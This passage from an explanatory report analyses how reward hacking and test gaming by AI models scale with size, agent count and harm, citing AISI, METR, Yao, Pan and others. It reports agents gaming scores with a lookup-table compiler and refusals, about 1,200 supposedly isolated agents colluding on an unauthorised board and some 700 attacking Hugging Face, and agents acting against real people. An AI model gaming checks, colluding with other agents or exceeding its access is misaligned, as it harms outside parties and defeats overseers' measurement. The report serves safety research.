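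The same behaviour can give very different cheating rates, depending on the denominator. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its runs, independently each time. If a study gives it ten runs at each task and counts the tasks on which it ever cheats, the expected rate is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If another study counts only successful runs, and 20 runs in 100 succeed, 10 of them by cheating, the rate is 50%.

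The studies described here measure different things, so averaging their results would not be meaningful. AISI's percentages concern rule-breaking, Yao and colleagues' concern responses that a judge model classified as hacking, and Zhao and colleagues' figures are differences between two pass rates.

### When cheating changes the measure of ability

The rule for scoring a cheating run can also change how capable a model appears. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. METR does not regard these figures as robust.

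Suppose a model attempts a group of long tasks 100 times. It succeeds honestly in 40 attempts, fails honestly in 30 and passes by cheating in 30. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%. If the evaluator leaves out the attempts with cheating, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

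Scoring cheating as either success or failure can bias any study of how cheating depends on ability. Counting it as success makes models that cheat more look more capable, which pushes the data towards a positive relationship, while counting it as failure does the opposite. Researchers can avoid this by measuring ability on separate tasks where cheating is impossible or very easy to catch.

### Many agents at once

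Running more agents can increase the danger even if no single agent is larger than before. More agents make more attempts, so it is more likely that at least one agent finds an exploit, as the rare-exploit calculation showed. If the agents can communicate, one agent's discovery can also change what the others do.

Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding an exploit by itself. If the agents are isolated, about one of them will use it on average. The chance that at least one finds it is $1 - 0.999^{1200}$, or about 70%. If an agent that finds it can tell the others and they all copy it, the expected number of agents using the exploit rises to about 840, even though no individual agent is better at finding exploits than before.

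In July 2026, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the main purpose seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked, more than to steal the answers.

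The case links a score to serious harm outside the test. It doesn't show how the risk depends on the number of agents, because it included no comparison with a smaller group or with agents that were actually isolated. Many of the 700 agents may have joined because of messages from others, so they don't count as 700 independent cases of cheating. The episode is closer to a single observation for estimating how often such attacks happen.

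### Rarer but worse?

A falling rate of cheating is reassuring only if the harm from each case doesn't rise faster. If $p$ is the probability of gaming in a run, $h$ the average harm when it happens and $N$ the number of runs, the expected harm is

$$H = N\,p\,h$$

Suppose a new system games its score in 1% of runs instead of 10%, but each case does 50 times as much harm. Expected harm per run is then five times as high. If the developer also runs the system ten times as often, total expected harm is 50 times as high.

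Yao and colleagues' stress test shows that hacking can become more severe as models grow without becoming much more frequent. With RLOO, the hacking rate hardly changed between 2 and 8 billion parameters, but the average loss of quality compared with the original model grew with each increase in size. Deliberate exploits were also rare in SpecBench, but one of them, the lookup-table compiler, was useless for anything except the visible tests.

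Neither example shows frequency falling while severity rises, but there are reasons to expect this. A more capable agent can do more with the same access, and developers tend to give capable agents more access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an event that the usual rates would not capture. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cybersecurity test. Some of the agents under test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do.

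A study that counts cheating runs would count such an event the same as a model reading a file it should have left alone. Incident reports describe the harm but seldom include how many similar runs passed without trouble. To find out whether gaming is becoming rarer but more harmful, researchers would need data on both frequency and harm for the same systems, over a period in which access and safeguards stayed the same or changed in recorded ways.

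### Which comparisons isolate size

An experiment on the effect of parameter count should use models from one family and keep the training data, reward, training method and evaluator the same. It should also repeat each run, because a search may find an exploit in one run and miss it in the next. Pan and colleagues' simulations meet most of these conditions for small networks, and Yao and colleagues' experiments meet many of them for language models.

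The amount of training is harder to hold constant. If every model trains for the same number of steps, a larger one may learn faster and reach a higher proxy score, so the comparison includes the effect of stronger optimisation. A developer who always trains for a fixed number of steps needs this comparison. To test whether larger models earn the same proxy score by worse means, researchers can instead compare the models' true scores when their proxy scores are equal.

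Even good comparisons may disagree. Yao and colleagues found less hacking in larger models, whereas Pan and colleagues' larger networks often earned less true reward. Beigi and colleagues found that larger models trained on proxy rewards began to reason explicitly about the proxy and how to satisfy it. The results may differ because greater size makes both the intended task and the exploit easier, and the outcome depends on which becomes easier faster.

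As models become larger, exploits can make up a smaller or larger share of their successes, depending on how difficult the exploit is. Suppose a small model solves a task as intended in 1% of attempts and exploits the score in 4%, so that exploits make up 80% of its successes. If a larger model solves the task as intended in 30% of attempts and exploits the score in 6%, that share falls to 17%. This could happen when the exploit is as simple as refusing to answer. If the exploit instead requires detailed knowledge of the testing software, a small model might solve the task as intended in 10% of attempts and find the exploit in 0.1%, while the rates for a larger model might be 30% and 10%. Exploits would then rise from 1% of successes to 25%.

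On this account, Pan and colleagues' traffic case counts as a difficult exploit, because small networks found the honest solution first. The account doesn't explain why larger models refused less often under Yao and colleagues' simplest reward, where refusing scored well even for a model that could have answered correctly. Researchers could test the account by giving models of several sizes two versions of the same task, one with an easy exploit and one with a difficult exploit, and measuring how often each model succeeded honestly before training began. If the account is right, the share of exploits should fall with model size when the exploit is easy and rise when it is difficult.
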